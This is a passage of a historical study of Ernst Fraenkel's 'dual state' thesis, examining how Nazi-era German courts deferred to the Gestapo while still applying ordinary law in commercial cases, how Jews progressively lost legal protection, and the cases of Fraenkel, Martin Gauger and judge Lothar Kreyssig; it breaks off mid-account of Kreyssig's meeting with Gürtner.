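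Fraenkel was most interested in general orders, because they allowed the Gestapo to remove a whole area of life from the courts at once. In the case before the court, the police had banned a rifle match at a shooting gallery. If the Gestapo decided that promoting marksmanship was the German Defence Association's responsibility, the gallery's owner had no remedy, even if the ban arose from his personal quarrel with the local shooting club.

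The limits of the Gestapo's field also did little to restrain it. *Die Gestapo im NS-Gau Thüringen*, a collection of documents, includes the January 1942 list of duties for the Gestapo office in Weimar. The office had desks for the Catholic Church, for Protestants and sects, and for general economic matters. One officer dealt with Jews, freemasons and foreign currency. Another dealt with foreigners, deserters, detective agencies, balloons and carrier pigeons. The list is later than Fraenkel's book and covers only one region, but it gives an idea of how much an official could call a Gestapo matter.

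The administrative courts could still hear cases that were not treated as political. In December 1938 the Prussian court was willing to consider the seizure of six dream books, two packs of fortune-telling cards and two copies of an astrological magazine. Fraenkel remarked that it could not have interfered with the confiscation of a papal encyclical. In the cases it could still hear, the court kept to fairly high standards. Hempfer finds that it did not narrow its review of vague legal terms or of errors in the use of discretion, and that the findings of party courts did not bind it.

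In criminal trials a defendant could still argue, at least in theory, that the order he had broken was invalid. A pastor tried this in Munich in 1937. The interior minister had used the fire decree to forbid clergy to read out the names of people who had left the church, and the pastor asked how this could protect the state from Communists. The court upheld the order, reasoning that reading out the names put pressure on people's freedom of religion and could cause resentment against a state that allowed this in violation of the constitution. The regime boasted of having abolished the constitution that the court relied on. Best, the Gestapo's legal counsel, considered the court's stretched idea of danger fictitious, and proposed that criminal courts should stop reviewing police orders as well.

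### Konflikt and the mayor of Eutin

The Gestapo law mentioned only the administrative courts, so a person harmed by the political police might still sue the state for damages in an ordinary civil court. In May 1936 the Reichsgericht refused to hear such a claim from a lawyer who had lost his licence over unfounded suspicions of Communist activity. It reasoned that political decisions were not suited to review by ordinary courts. In March 1937 it took the opposite view in an almost identical case, holding that the state was liable for its servants' unlawful acts, political or not, and that even the laws of the Third Reich had not changed this.

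Fraenkel thought the second ruling led directly to the dual state, although it looks like a recovery of the rule of law. Section 147 of the new Civil Servants' Law, issued on 26 January 1937, had reintroduced an older procedure called Konflikt. If someone sued the state in a civil court over an official's conduct, the highest administrative authority could transfer the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, whose decision was final. That court would not examine whether the Gestapo had acted lawfully, so a claim about the Gestapo would fail there. If the authority did not intervene, the civil court would apply the ordinary law of damages.

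Konflikt thus let the administration, which was the defendant's side, decide which of the two systems handled a case. Fraenkel infers from the timing that the Reichsgericht was free to state the law of liability in generous terms because the political authorities could remove any case that might embarrass them. The new law and the second ruling were five weeks apart, but he quotes no passage in which the judges connected them.

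The Reichsgericht saw Konflikt differently, holding that section 147 moved a claim to a different court without changing the law that applied to it. Fraenkel rejected this, and for claims against the Gestapo he was surely right, since a right to damages is useless before a court that will not examine whether the defendant did wrong. The Reichsgericht's view may have been fair enough for claims over ordinary officials' mistakes, which the Supreme Administrative Court was still willing to examine.

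Officials had tried to use Konflikt before the new law, not always successfully. At a public meeting, a National Socialist in East Prussia had accused a businessman of giving nothing to the Winter Relief, the regime's charity drive. The businessman won an injunction in the lower courts. The provincial governor then invoked Konflikt because he thought only political authorities should decide political questions. In June 1936 the court that settled disputes over jurisdiction declined the case on technical grounds. Fraenkel expected the regime to close this gap soon by giving party officials the same protection as civil servants.

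A law of 13 December 1934 had already created a similar mechanism for claims that arose from the Nazi takeover. It allowed the interior minister to halt a lawsuit and refer the claim to an administrative authority, which would decide it by what seemed equitable rather than by the legal code. The law was applied to the former mayor of Eutin, in northern Germany, whose case the Reichsgericht described in a judgment of 7 September 1937.

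The Nazis had removed the mayor from office when they took power. At first the authorities wanted to prosecute him for misconduct, which would have meant a charge and a trial, but they soon dropped this plan and put him in protective custody on 24 July 1933. After his lawyer negotiated with a government representative, the mayor signed a statement on 4 August giving up his salary and all other claims. He also agreed to pay 3,000 marks for the damage he had supposedly done to Eutin's reputation, although German law did not provide for such a payment in a case like his.

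In return, the new mayor and the head of the regional administration declared the matter closed, promised not to make difficulties for him, and released him from custody. They also had him and his lawyer declare that they had made all their statements "of their own free will" and without duress.

Much of this looked like an ordinary settlement. Both sides had representatives, made concessions and put the terms in writing. But the mayor had been in custody without trial for eleven days and faced a concentration camp if he refused. The authorities evidently wanted the declaration because they saw that these circumstances might raise doubts. Fraenkel noted that the legal term for such conduct was robbery and extortion.

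The mayor later sued to withdraw his waiver because he had signed it under duress. The interior minister declared that the case fell within his own jurisdiction under the law of 1934, and the courts dismissed the suit without hearing it. No court reviewed the minister's declaration or decided whether the mayor had signed freely.

Citizens could also be punished for relying on an official assurance of freedom. One civil servant gave a considerable part of his income to private charities but refused to contribute to the Winter Relief, which officials had always described as voluntary. In June 1937 the Supreme Disciplinary Court punished him, holding that his refusal abused the liberty Hitler had granted in the confidence that Germans would not misuse it.

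### What courts accepted as a valid order

Courts also enforced orders that lacked the proper legal form. In November 1934 a labour court in Berlin considered an order that Hitler had signed but that had never appeared in any official publication. It was also unclear whether he had signed it as head of the government, who could make law, or as head of the party, who could not. The judges replied that it was up to Hitler to decide in which capacity he was acting, and that it was "sufficient that the name Adolf Hitler is affixed to the order".

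The appeal court in Hamburg reached a similar result in March 1936. Hitler had created the office of Reich Press Leader by a party order in January 1934, with authority to take all steps necessary for the job. The Press Leader removed a newspaper's editor-in-chief, whose contract was irrevocable until 1940, and the editor sued for his salary. The court conceded that the order lacked the form required by the Enabling Act but held that it was binding. It told the editor that his objections ignored the close relationship between the Leader and his followers, and added that courts had to accept the Press Leader's decisions even when they seemed inequitable.

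Fraenkel called the argument obviously illogical, because the court had derived a party leader's powers from powers that parliament had given to the government. These two courts applied only half of a pedigree test, since they still checked who had issued an order but no longer checked the procedure.

Lesser officials benefited too. A mayor had told people that a man was the illegitimate son of a Jewish horse dealer. The man asked for an injunction, arguing that the mayor had acted out of personal motives. In February 1936 the Reichsgericht turned him down. It presumed that the mayor had spoken in his official capacity, given his position and the party's great concern with descent, and it held that the ordinary courts could not review an official act even if the motives were bad.

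The emigrated Jewish lawyer who could not get his birth certificate had a stronger case than any of these plaintiffs, because the law expressly placed registrars under court supervision. A municipal court ordered the registrar to issue the document. A higher court reversed the order, and in November 1936 the Reichsgericht upheld the reversal. It held that the registrar had to follow the Gestapo's instruction and that no court could examine the reasons for it. The judges said this had been true even before the Gestapo law.

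An official at the Ministry of Justice said further discussion was unnecessary because any other decision "would have been impossible". Fraenkel disagreed because he thought the whole theory depended on this point. If a birth certificate could endanger the state, the police could treat anything as political.

In September 1935 the Reichsgericht warned against arbitrary interpretation of the fire decree, but the only example it gave of something that could not be treated as political was traffic regulations. In January 1937 the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court gave up even this example, in the case of a man who had applied for a driving licence after six months in a concentration camp for attacks on the government. Such attacks were a crime, and a court could have tried him for them, but none had. Fraenkel could not tell why from the judgment and wondered whether there had been too little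 evidence.

The administrative court admitted that political considerations had not previously affected driving licences. It refused the licence anyway, reasoning that "there are no longer any aspects of life which are non-political" in the nation's struggle to preserve itself. The court used the man's detention as a reason to deny an application he had made through regular channels, although he had never had a chance to defend himself against the original accusation. This extended the harm beyond his detention without any further action by the Gestapo.

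### The last word

The courts gave way in all these rulings. Best's remark that the Gestapo "always has the last word", made about confiscating pedlars' licences, refers to cases in which a court resisted.

Best was stating a policy, and Fraenkel does not document a case in which the Gestapo applied it to a pedlar. He admitted that official evidence of such reversals was hard to find, because the measures had no basis in law and the authorities therefore did not publish them. He relied instead on lawyers who took the practice for granted. Hans Thieme of the University of Breslau wrote in 1935 that some people whom a court had acquitted should be dealt with "through publicity or protective custody". In 1937 a Cologne attorney concluded in an administrative law journal that citizens had no legal duty to fly the swastika flag on festive occasions, but that failing to do so might reveal a lack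 of National Socialist attitude, which a concentration camp could remedy.

Best's remark appeared in the newspaper *Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung* in June 1938. Three months later the Reichsgericht upheld the conviction of the pastor who had prayed for a social worker in protective custody. He had given the date of her detention and mentioned the court's decision, but he had not said that her detention was wrong. The judges inferred this criticism from his putting the two facts together and held that it was a breach of the peace.

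The pastor had given one example of a practice that Best had announced as a general rule. Fraenkel named only three high officials as free to mention the practice: Best, police chief Heinrich Himmler, and the Nazi minister Hans Frank.

The Gestapo eventually stopped relying on the decree of 28 February 1933, which the courts had stretched so far on its behalf. Archivportal-D's catalogue entry *Nicht angeführt (Rechtsgrundlage für staatspoliz. Anordnungen)* describes a circular sent to the Gestapo's regional offices on 15 April 1940. According to the circular, the Gestapo's orders got their legal force from its overall mission rather than from the decree.

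## Court decisions where ordinary law continued, and for whom

The same courts went on deciding commercial cases by the old rules. Fraenkel told his readers they could see this by picking any volume of a German civil court's decisions at random. He left cases involving Jews out of this part of his evidence because he thought that whether a normative state existed and whether it protected Jews were separate questions.

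### Six business cases

German trade law rested on the freedom to run a business. Radical Nazis regarded this freedom as a relic of liberalism and wanted officials to be able to restrict a firm without a statute. The Prussian Supreme Administrative Court rejected this in August 1936, in a dispute whose parties Fraenkel does not describe. It reasoned that such a general power would make all existing trade regulation pointless, and that only a new law could add restrictions. Like Göring in 1934, it cited obedience to Hitler as a reason for keeping the old law, because legislation was "the domain of the Leader". Less than five months earlier, the same court had stopped reviewing police orders in political matters.

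A Bavarian municipality had agreed in 1882 to contribute to the living of the local Catholic priest. After 1933 it wanted to stop paying, arguing that political conditions had been very different when it made the contract. Nazi lawyers relied heavily on a similar doctrine in foreign affairs, under which international law lets a state leave a treaty when circumstances have changed fundamentally. In June 1936 the Bavarian Administrative Court held the municipality to its contract. It called the sanctity of contract "the basis of economic life" and would allow exceptions only in very unusual cases, as German courts had done before 1933. The congregation won despite the regime's conflict with the Catholic Church.

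In the property case, a sheep owner wanted to graze the animals in someone else's woods, which had not yet been put to economic use, and invoked the slogan "public interest comes before self-interest" from the Nazi party's programme of 1920. The head of the district administration agreed and issued a special decree in the sheep owner's favour. In June 1937 the Kammergericht ruled for the landowner. It held that the authorities could limit property rights only in exceptional cases specified by law, and only in the regular legal form.

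In a case of May 1937, the alarm-clock manufacturers' association sued a member for selling inferior clocks at an exorbitant price. It argued that National Socialism required a just price and that charging an unjust one was therefore unfair competition. The appeal court in Hamburg answered that the state had not regulated the price of alarm clocks, so supply and demand still determined it.

The labour case went to the Reich Labour Court in April 1936. A branch manager had tried to rent for herself the shop where she worked. The German Labour Front, the Nazi organisation that had replaced the trade unions, negotiated with the building's owner without her employer's knowledge. The firm dismissed her, and she sued over inadequate notice. The court ruled for the employer, holding that the Labour Front had to obey the law like any other public corporation and that its interference was illegal.

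Fraenkel thought a case on intangible property was perhaps the most important German civil case in the years just before he wrote. A record manufacturer sued the German Broadcasting Company for playing its records without paying a fee. The broadcaster replied that broadcasting was part of national policy, so the courts had no jurisdiction, and that in any case it used the records for the national welfare. Two lower courts sided with the broadcaster. On 14 November 1936 the Reichsgericht ruled against it, because free use would practically amount to expropriation.

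The defendant was more powerful than this account suggests. Apel (2010), in *Das Reichsgericht, das Urheberrecht und das Parteiprogramm der NSDAP*, notes that the state owned the whole company and that Goebbels represented the state in its affairs. In 1934 the Reichsgericht had refused to let the slogan about the public interest override the copyright statute. In 1936 it accepted the slogan and used the party programme against the broadcaster. The programme obliged everyone to work for the common good, and the judges reasoned that creative people would do this best if they could count on being paid. Apel asks why judges who could use the programme this way so easily did not do so more often.

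The Nazi programme was vague enough to support opposite legal conclusions. In 1937 the Reichsgericht dismissed the claim of a child paralysed after a compulsory vaccination, remarking that the Nazi idea of the state required sacrifice. Critics of the decision started from the same idea of community and concluded that the state should pay. Courts could also postpone applying the clear parts of the programme. A debtor in Hamburg refused to pay mortgage interest because the programme promised to abolish "interest slavery". The court ruled against the debtor and left it to Hitler and the government to decide when to abolish it.

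Most of the winners in these cases were owners, employers or creditors. Workers had less to gain from judges who applied the law as written. A Bavarian police decree of 1887 forbade unmarried labourers to possess a certain type of knife and listed them with beggars, vagrants, "gypsies" and the mentally deficient. In August 1936 the appeal court in Munich upheld the decree and saw no conflict with the Nazi promise of a national community without classes.

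### The wage claim against the SA

These decisions would have meant little if the ruling party had been exempt from the law. The SA claimed such an exemption when a dismissed employee sued it for the salary due to him under the law on notice periods. It argued that state courts had no authority over it because Hitler had declared at the 1935 party rally that the party controlled the state. Fraenkel compared the claimed exemption to diplomatic immunity.

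On 10 February 1937 the Reich Labour Court rejected the claim. It did not dispute that the party stood above the state, but held that in its relations with individuals the party was subject to "the general rules of public life". It relied on a Stettin case in which the appeal court had awarded damages to a person injured by a party-owned car. In that case the party had argued that its funds served the public good and that no court could order it to pay them to private persons.

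The SA ruling, which Fraenkel considered basic to his theory, covered only the party's ordinary dealings. In 1935 a merchant in Wuppertal, an "Aryan" in the language of the time, was losing business because a competitor's son had spread a rumour that he was Jewish. The merchant won in the lower court. On appeal, the son changed his defence and stressed that he was a leading officer of the Nazi artisans' guild. The appeal court in Düsseldorf dismissed the complaint, treating the rumour as an official act because spreading the party's ideas was part of the son's duties. His party office had made a dispute between competitors a political matter, in which the truth of the rumour made no difference.

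### Partial protection for Jews, and the Charell case

Jewish businesspeople could still win some cases in the regime's first years. In November 1935 the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court overruled a lower court in Cologne, which had declared that Jewish merchants had a reputation for unreliability and had to be excluded from economic life. In February 1936 the Reichsgericht ruled against an insurance agent who had tried to win clients by circulating a list of a rival company's directors whose names sounded Jewish. The judges said such facts had nothing to do with the company's commercial merits, but the court overruled this decision three years later.

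Fraenkel also counted a Reichsgericht judgment of July 1934 as a sign of restraint, because the court held that courts need not apply Nazi views beyond the limits set by legislation. Apel cites the same judgment as a notorious injustice. It allowed people to contest their marriages, even those from before 1933, because they had been mistaken about their spouse's "race". No statute provided for this. Both descriptions can be true, since the judges declined to adopt a general racial rule but applied an ordinary provision on mistakes to mistakes about race.

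Jews could lose legal protection earlier in matters outside business. In August 1936 a Berlin court took an adopted "Aryan" child away from its Jewish parents and ordered the father to keep paying for its support. The court wrote that the principle of public before private interest applied "particularly to the Jewish members of the German state", though the same principle failed a year later against the owner of the woods.

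The Reichsgericht went furthest in a case about the Jewish film director Eric Charell. According to Fraenkel, Charell sued a film company for his salary and lost. Krach (2005), in *Herzfelder ./. Schweitzer Verlag, OLG München 5 U 791/37*, instead identifies the plaintiff as the film company, Ufa, which was suing a publishing agency to recover 26,000 marks. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's news report of the ruling, *Reich Court Considers Film Foreign if Jew Participates*, likewise describes a film company suing for the return of an advance.

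On 24 February 1933 Ufa agreed to pay 130,000 marks, with a first instalment of 26,000, for the rights to a work by Charell, who was also to direct the film. A clause allowed Ufa to withdraw and recover its money if Charell could not direct because of illness, death or a similar reason. Ufa withdrew on 5 April 1933.

The Kammergericht conceded that Charell was able to direct. But it held that the purpose of the contract was a first-rate film, that a film by him would probably have been unusable in Germany, and that the obstacle therefore lay in his person. The agency objected that a reason similar to illness or death had to be a physical or mental incapacity, not a person's descent. On 27 June 1936 the Reichsgericht rejected this objection. It reasoned that, in the Nazi view, only people of German descent had full legal standing. It held that a change in someone's standing on racial grounds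 recognised by law could count as the equivalent of illness or death if it prevented him from performing a contract.

The judges compared the change to "civil death", an old term for the loss of all rights, and called the comparison "unbedenklich anwendbar" ("unqualifiedly applicable" in the English edition of Fraenkel's book). Fraenkel wrote that Germany's highest court had used a few technical terms to condemn more than 600,000 people to civil death. His mistake about the parties does not affect this point, and Krach also reads the judgment as saying that Jews no longer had full legal capacity.

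The law recognised very few racial distinctions when Ufa's board decided to drop Charell on 29 March 1933. The first statutes against Jewish civil servants and lawyers came nine days later, and they did not apply to film directors. The board's minutes, published as *On the Continued Employment of Jewish Staff Members and Employees*, mention the resistance it expected from nationalist audiences. The commercial risk may have been real, but at the same meeting the board planned to let another director on its list of Jewish staff finish a film before his contract ran out. Ufa therefore chose to drop Charell, though the courts treated this as a misfortune that had befallen him.

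### A Jewish author who won

In Munich, a similar comparison with illness and death helped a Jewish plaintiff. Felix Herzfelder, a lawyer, had written the inheritance law section of a leading commentary on the Civil Code since its first edition in 1898. His publisher dropped him in December 1933 because he was Jewish. Under his contract, he or his heirs were to receive at least half of the previous edition's fee if death or lasting illness kept him from finishing the new one. The Munich courts accepted that the publisher could not be expected to print a Jew's work. But they treated his exclusion like an illness and ruled that the publisher owed him 7,000 marks, payable in instalments as the new edition appeared.

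When the first 1,855 marks fell due in 1937, the publisher refused to pay. It submitted an opinion from the Nazi party's legal office, and its lawyer produced newspaper articles that called the unnamed author a Shylock. The presiding judge, Hans Ehard, asked the lawyer whether he was saying that Herzfelder had to lose because he was a Jew. On 25 November 1937 the appeal court upheld the order to pay and cited the Charell judgment in support. Krach found records of further payments in 1942 and 1944, after Herzfelder had fled to Palestine.

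The law journals printed the Charell judgment in full, but the *Juristische Wochenschrift* printed only a headnote from the first Munich appeal ruling, in 1935, stating that a publisher need not go on publishing a Jewish author. The headnote omitted that the author had won compensation. The 1937 judgment apparently remained unpublished. This weakens Fraenkel's defence of published judgments as evidence, at least for cases involving Jews, because the journals could leave out a Jewish litigant's success, though one case cannot show how often this happened.

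### From the economy to the home

By 1937 courts were accepting illegal pressure from the party as a reason to rule against Jews. Two partners, one of them Jewish, owned a tobacco shop for sailors in the free port of Hamburg. The party's district leader threatened to take away the shop's licence, contrary to two orders of the Ministry of Economics, and the non-Jewish partner asked a court to dissolve the partnership. The court did so in May 1937, reasoning that nobody could expect him to oppose the district leader. Two months later the labour court in Saalfeld upheld a textile factory's dismissal of a Jewish employee because the factory would otherwise have lost the party's business.

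In 1938 the exclusion reached housing. German law protected tenants, including Jews, from eviction unless they owed rent or had otherwise broken the lease. Several municipal courts applied this protection to Jewish tenants, and the Nazi press insulted the courts for it. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Supreme Court Decision on the Nuremberg Race Laws* explains that the Nazis wanted racial inequality to apply throughout civil and criminal law but left the practical details to the courts.

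In September 1938 a court in the Berlin district of Schöneberg held that the tenants of a building formed a "residential community", which was part of the ethnic community, so Jews could not belong to it or claim its protection. The judge's evidence for the residential community was that the tenants might have to protect themselves from air raids together. Fraenkel observed that families in the district's tenements could live side by side for years without greeting each other.

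On 7 November 1938, three days before the date Fraenkel gives for that month's pogrom, the regional court in Berlin abandoned such constructions and declared that the case did not concern tenancy law but "a fundamental outlook on life". The court argued that if the government had to order every act against Jews individually, Jews would enjoy the protection of the law, which it said obviously made no sense.

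Fraenkel gave an economic explanation for this sequence. While Jews still ran shops and factories, treating them arbitrarily would have disturbed business in general, so the courts had to give them some protection. Once the regime had driven them out of economic life, it could take away the rest of their rights without harming the economy. He associated the earlier policy with Hjalmar Schacht, the economics minister, and saw the Hamburg decision as Schacht's defeat by the party authorities.

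The dates of most of the business cases fit this explanation. The Charell ruling fits less well, because it concerned a commercial contract and came while many Jews were still in business. In Hamburg and Saalfeld, the courts' refusal to protect Jews helped deprive them of their livelihoods, so it was partly a cause of their exclusion from the economy. The explanation therefore seems to account better for why the regime waited than for why it acted.

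For everyone else, judges tried to keep the law intact. In November 1937 the Reichsgericht enforced the one-year limit for contesting a child's paternity, although the limit conflicted with Nazi ideas about blood. The court left open whether it would have ruled differently if "racial differences" had been involved. Kohlrausch, a professor of criminal law in Berlin, doubted that judges could confine arbitrariness in this way. He criticised a Reichsgericht decision on "racial disgrace", the crime of sexual relations between Jews and "Aryans", and warned that such rulings would encourage other courts to do what they had not dared before.

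A litigant's chances depended on who he was as well as on the court and its procedure. On 10 February 1937 the Reich Labour Court held the SA to the ordinary law of wages. On 20 March it justified denying Jews legal protection on the ground that most of the population, even outside the party, had accepted the party's racial principles. The court's record in wage disputes would therefore have been a good reason for an "Aryan" employee, but not a Jewish one, to trust it.

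People the courts excluded also tended to disappear from the record. Fraenkel wrote that Jews by then sued "Aryans" only in the most unusual circumstances, so an occasional win hardly mattered. He suggested opening a volume of decisions at random, but readers who did so would find landowners and manufacturers receiving careful judgments and miss the claims that Jews had given up hope of bringing.

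## Case reports from lawyers and judges inside the system

Law journals reported court decisions, but rarely what the police did to the winner afterwards or why a defendant had pleaded guilty. Fraenkel knew such things from his own practice, but he kept his cases out of the 1941 book, partly to protect his clients. Several readers regretted this, so he added accounts of two cases to the German edition of 1974. He was then 75 and no longer quite sure of the year of the second case.

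### The Freethinkers' wage claim

Fraenkel got the idea of the dual state from the first case. His clients, Delatowsky and others, had worked for the German Freethinkers' Union, an association that promoted free thought and ran a burial business. When the Nazis came to power, the police stopped the association's political activity but kept the burial business going. The dismissed employees claimed compensation under a 1932 wage agreement, which the association, now under Nazi control, disputed.

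Two courts dismissed the claim because the employees could not produce the agreement in writing. The trade unions that had signed it were in Nazi hands too, and the officials who had negotiated it were unemployed and could not remember enough of it. At the end of 1933 an employee of the German Labour Front contacted Fraenkel and offered the lawyers on both sides access to a signed copy. He had been an official of a nationalist clerks' union for decades. The Nazis were now taking over his union as they had taken over the socialist ones, and he wanted to outwit them once before he lost his job.

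On 7 November 1934 the Reich Labour Court rejected Fraenkel's appeal but pointed out that his clients could sue for a retrial based on the new document. They did so and won in the regional court. The association appealed, and the case went to the Reich Labour Court a second time.

Fraenkel asked the court to appoint him as his clients' legal aid lawyer. Before the court decided, he read in the newspapers that the minister of justice, Franz Gürtner, had barred Jewish lawyers from legal aid work. He raised this with the court's president, Oegg. Oegg replied that only legislation proclaimed in the correct form could bind him, and that a newspaper announcement did not meet that requirement. He then handed Fraenkel a certificate of appointment that he had already signed.

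Oegg applied a pedigree test, and it helped a Jewish lawyer. Oegg did not have to call the minister's order unjust, because it had not reached him in the proper way. Other judges were less strict about form. In the same month as the first Delatowsky ruling, a Berlin labour court had enforced an order of Hitler's that had never been officially published. The protection therefore depended on having a judge who wanted to insist on the rules.

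At the hearing on 25 July 1936, a second lawyer sat beside the association's usual one, Meissinger, and did not introduce himself. Meissinger, an old opponent of Fraenkel's, whispered to him, "Careful, Gestapo." The Gestapo argued that it had dissolved the old association and founded a new one, which did not owe the old one's debts. Fraenkel answered that the association was still the same legal person because the burial business had never stopped, and that the civil code gave the state no way to create an association out of nothing. The other side's lawyer said that anything the Gestapo considered necessary was legally effective. Fraenkel asked whether it could even dissolve a marriage. "Without a doubt," the lawyer said, and the presiding judge closed the hearing.

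The court ruled for the employees the same day. It held that one association could validly replace another only by following the civil code's procedures. A few days later Fraenkel received a copy of a Gestapo order that confiscated his clients' compensation for the benefit of the Prussian state.

The Gestapo did not need to overturn the judgment, because it could confiscate the money. This is an example of Best's "last word", for which Fraenkel had found little official evidence. In the court's official reports, the judgment looks like a victory for dismissed workers over the political police. Only Fraenkel's account mentions the confiscation. The table of cases in his 1941 book lists neither Delatowsky ruling, presumably because even a page reference could have led the Gestapo to his clients.

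### The lawyer as switchman

In his last years of practice, Fraenkel told friends that he worked as a railway switchman (Weichensteller). He considered it an essential part of his job to keep cases in the normative state and out of the prerogative state. Colleagues he trusted told him that they, too, had repeatedly tried to get their clients sentenced in court, because a prison term had an end date, while protective custody lasted as long as the police wished. Meierhenrich adds that some judges, whom Fraenkel called "humane judges", cooperated by imposing long prison sentences to keep defendants out of the camps.

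Fraenkel's second case, probably from 1938, was of this kind. A Jewish man had stopped at a bus stop to look at a display case with the latest issue of *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic weekly. He muttered that the paper was showing something old. A member of the SA whom he had not noticed arrested him for insulting Hitler. The man told Fraenkel that he had meant a photograph, supposedly of terrible conditions in the Soviet Union, that he had seen some time before in another magazine, *Die Woche*.

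Fraenkel went to the Berlin State Library, found the photograph, saw that his client was right and obtained a copy of the magazine. He thought that with this evidence the judge would very probably cancel the arrest warrant and drop the case. But the Gestapo had issued its own warrant, and Fraenkel could not negotiate with its officers because a sign at the entrance to their headquarters barred Jews. He explained to his client that the Gestapo was more likely to let the matter rest if the court punished him than if it dropped the case. The client asked whether it might be smarter not to use the magazine at all, and Fraenkel said he had been thinking exactly that.

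The man pleaded guilty. He told the judge that these were difficult times for Jews, that his wife was seriously ill, and that he had no idea why he had made such a ridiculous claim about the picture. The SA man testified that the remark had deeply hurt him as a soldier of the Führer. The prosecutor argued that presenting an old picture as new would be a fraud, like selling old wine as young, so the defendant had slandered the paper. Fraenkel did not challenge this odd comparison, although old wine usually costs more, and spoke only about the sentence. He did not ask the court to count the time his client had already spent in custody. The client served a relatively short sentence, was released, and was never sent to a concentration camp.

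The file of this case records a confession, a witness and a mild sentence. In fact the defendant had told the truth, and he and his lawyer had hidden the proof. Readers cannot learn this sort of thing from published judgments, so a lawyer's report is much more useful here.

But Fraenkel's report cannot show that the plan was necessary. He did not know what the Gestapo would have done after an acquittal, and it could still have arrested his client at the prison gate. Lawyers had to guess what would satisfy the police, and their guesses differed. Meierhenrich writes that defence lawyers commonly pushed for long sentences because a short one might also lead to a camp. He cites this case as an example, although here a short sentence was enough. Fraenkel chose two cases to illustrate a theory and did not say how many clients he had saved in this way or how many the police took anyway, so his report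 cannot show how often the tactic worked.

Douglas Morris's *Legal Sabotage* (2020), the first detailed account of Fraenkel's career under the Nazis, treats his court work as part of his resistance, alongside his underground work and *The Dual State*. Morris, a retired defence lawyer interviewed for The Forward's *During WWII, a heroic Jewish lawyer warned against the dangers* (2026), says the regime did not at first see lawyers as a serious threat, which allowed Fraenkel to pass information between dissidents and write five pamphlets for the resistance. In court, Fraenkel avoided provocation and argued as if the normal legal system still existed, and he sometimes won an acquittal or a light sentence.

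Outside court, Fraenkel wrote against the regime. One of his pamphlets, "The Point of Illegal Work", argued that Germans should resist it. He discussed some of his articles on walks with a leader of a socialist resistance group, then dictated them to him. A 1934 article was a case report that followed a Berlin metalworker, Oskar Schulze, from the investigation to the verdict. Fraenkel presented the case as "an everyday occurrence". He used the courts wherever they could still help a client, but he did not think their regular procedure meant that the regime deserved obedience.

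### Martin Gauger and Werner Best

From about 1935 Fraenkel also advised the church lawyer Martin Gauger, whom he had met through the prison chaplain at Tegel in Berlin. Gauger was a pastor's son with conservative views. He gave up a promising career as a prosecutor in 1934 because he would not swear loyalty to Hitler, according to *Die Entscheidung konnte mir niemand abnehmen* (Böhm, 1997), which draws on his Gestapo file and family letters. He then went to work for the Confessing Church in Berlin. His work there included collecting court decisions on religion and sending a monthly digest to the lawyers who defended the church's members.

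The police were now doing to the churches what they had done to the unions a few years earlier, so Fraenkel could speak from experience. The two men began with technical questions of law, but often talked late into the night about the dual state. Both were astonished at how wrong they had been about each other's kind before 1933. Early one morning they founded a "United Front of Natural Lawyers", and their conversations influenced the book's chapter on legal philosophy.

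Gauger sometimes got results by negotiating. In the spring of 1937 he helped settle a church dispute in Lübeck, where the pro-Nazi church leadership had dismissed nine pastors and an organist had been sent to a concentration camp. The authorities lifted all the penalties. He had less success that autumn. Alfred Rosenberg, the Nazi ideologue, had attacked the Protestant churches in a pamphlet and expressly invited replies. When the churches published one, the Gestapo seized the firm that had printed it. Gauger appealed to Göring, to Best at the Gestapo and to two ministries. None of them helped, and a party member got the firm, worth an estimated 400,000 marks, for 20,000.

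Gauger got an appointment with Best about the confiscated church funds only after many failed attempts. At the meeting, he is supposed to have explained the dual state to Best, and Fraenkel says Best's 1937 article then repeated the argument. Fraenkel does not say whether the church got its money back.

The story is second-hand. Gauger told it to Fraenkel one evening, and Fraenkel published it more than thirty years after Gauger's death. Böhm confirms that Gauger dealt with Best, but about the printing firm and in the autumn of 1937, which seems late for an article in that year's yearbook. Perhaps there were two meetings. Best may also have needed less prompting than Fraenkel believed, since keeping the courts away from the Gestapo was part of his daily work. If the story is true, though, it shows that exposure did little against a man like Best, who found Gauger's description of the system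 from its victims' side useful.

After the invasion of Poland, Gauger refused to serve in the army, even without a weapon. The regime killed him in 1941, when he was 35. He probably died at Pirna-Sonnenstein, a killing centre for disabled people that also received prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp, though Fraenkel places his death at Buchenwald itself. Böhm devotes a chapter to the transports from Buchenwald.

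### A judge asks for the law

Lothar Kreyssig, a judge at the local court in Brandenburg, west of Berlin, came across the killing of disabled people through his work supervising the guardianship of mentally ill patients. *Ein unbequemer Amtsrichter im Dritten Reich* (Gruchmann, 1984) reconstructs his career from his personnel file. Kreyssig was born in the same year as Fraenkel and, like him, had fought in the First World War. He belonged to the Confessing Church and had been in trouble since 1933, when he walked out of a ceremony before a portrait of Hitler was unveiled. The party twice demanded his removal, but his superiors valued his work and kept him. In 1939 he told the Gestapo that the state's orders for the Protestant church were an injustice that used the appearance of formal legality.

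In 1940 Kreyssig discovered that patients from an asylum in his district were disappearing. Officials were secretly moving them to Hartheim in Austria, where they were killed, without informing the guardianship judges. On 8 July he wrote to his superior, the president of the Kammergericht. He objected on religious grounds, but also because of what the killings would do to people's sense of law. He wrote that whole areas of life were exempt from the law, "completely" so in the concentration camps and now in the asylums too. He admitted that the guardianship statute gave him no clear power to intervene, but he considered it a judge's duty to stand up for the law, and he asked for information and advice.

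This is almost a description of the prerogative state, and Kreyssig cannot have taken it from Fraenkel's book, which had not yet been published. In that respect he is a better witness for the theory than Best. As a judge, he had seen the law cease to apply in one area after another and had reached the same conclusion as Fraenkel.

The president thought the letter improper and wanted Kreyssig to withdraw it. When he refused, it went to the Ministry of Justice. Roland Freisler, a senior official there, spoke with him twice but could not give him a satisfactory legal basis for the killings, because the ministry had not yet been informed about them. Freisler did tell him that Philipp Bouhler, the head of Hitler's private chancellery, was responsible. Kreyssig reported Bouhler to the public prosecutor in Potsdam for murder and never heard back. He also wrote to several asylums, forbidding them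 to move any of his wards without his consent.

The governor of the province protested against this ban, and on 13 November 1940 Gürtner, the minister of justice, summoned Kreyssig. Gürtner offered to let him withdraw the ban and explain that he was now satisfied that the law did not require a guardianship judge's consent. Gürtner then showed him a photocopy of the document authorizing the killings.

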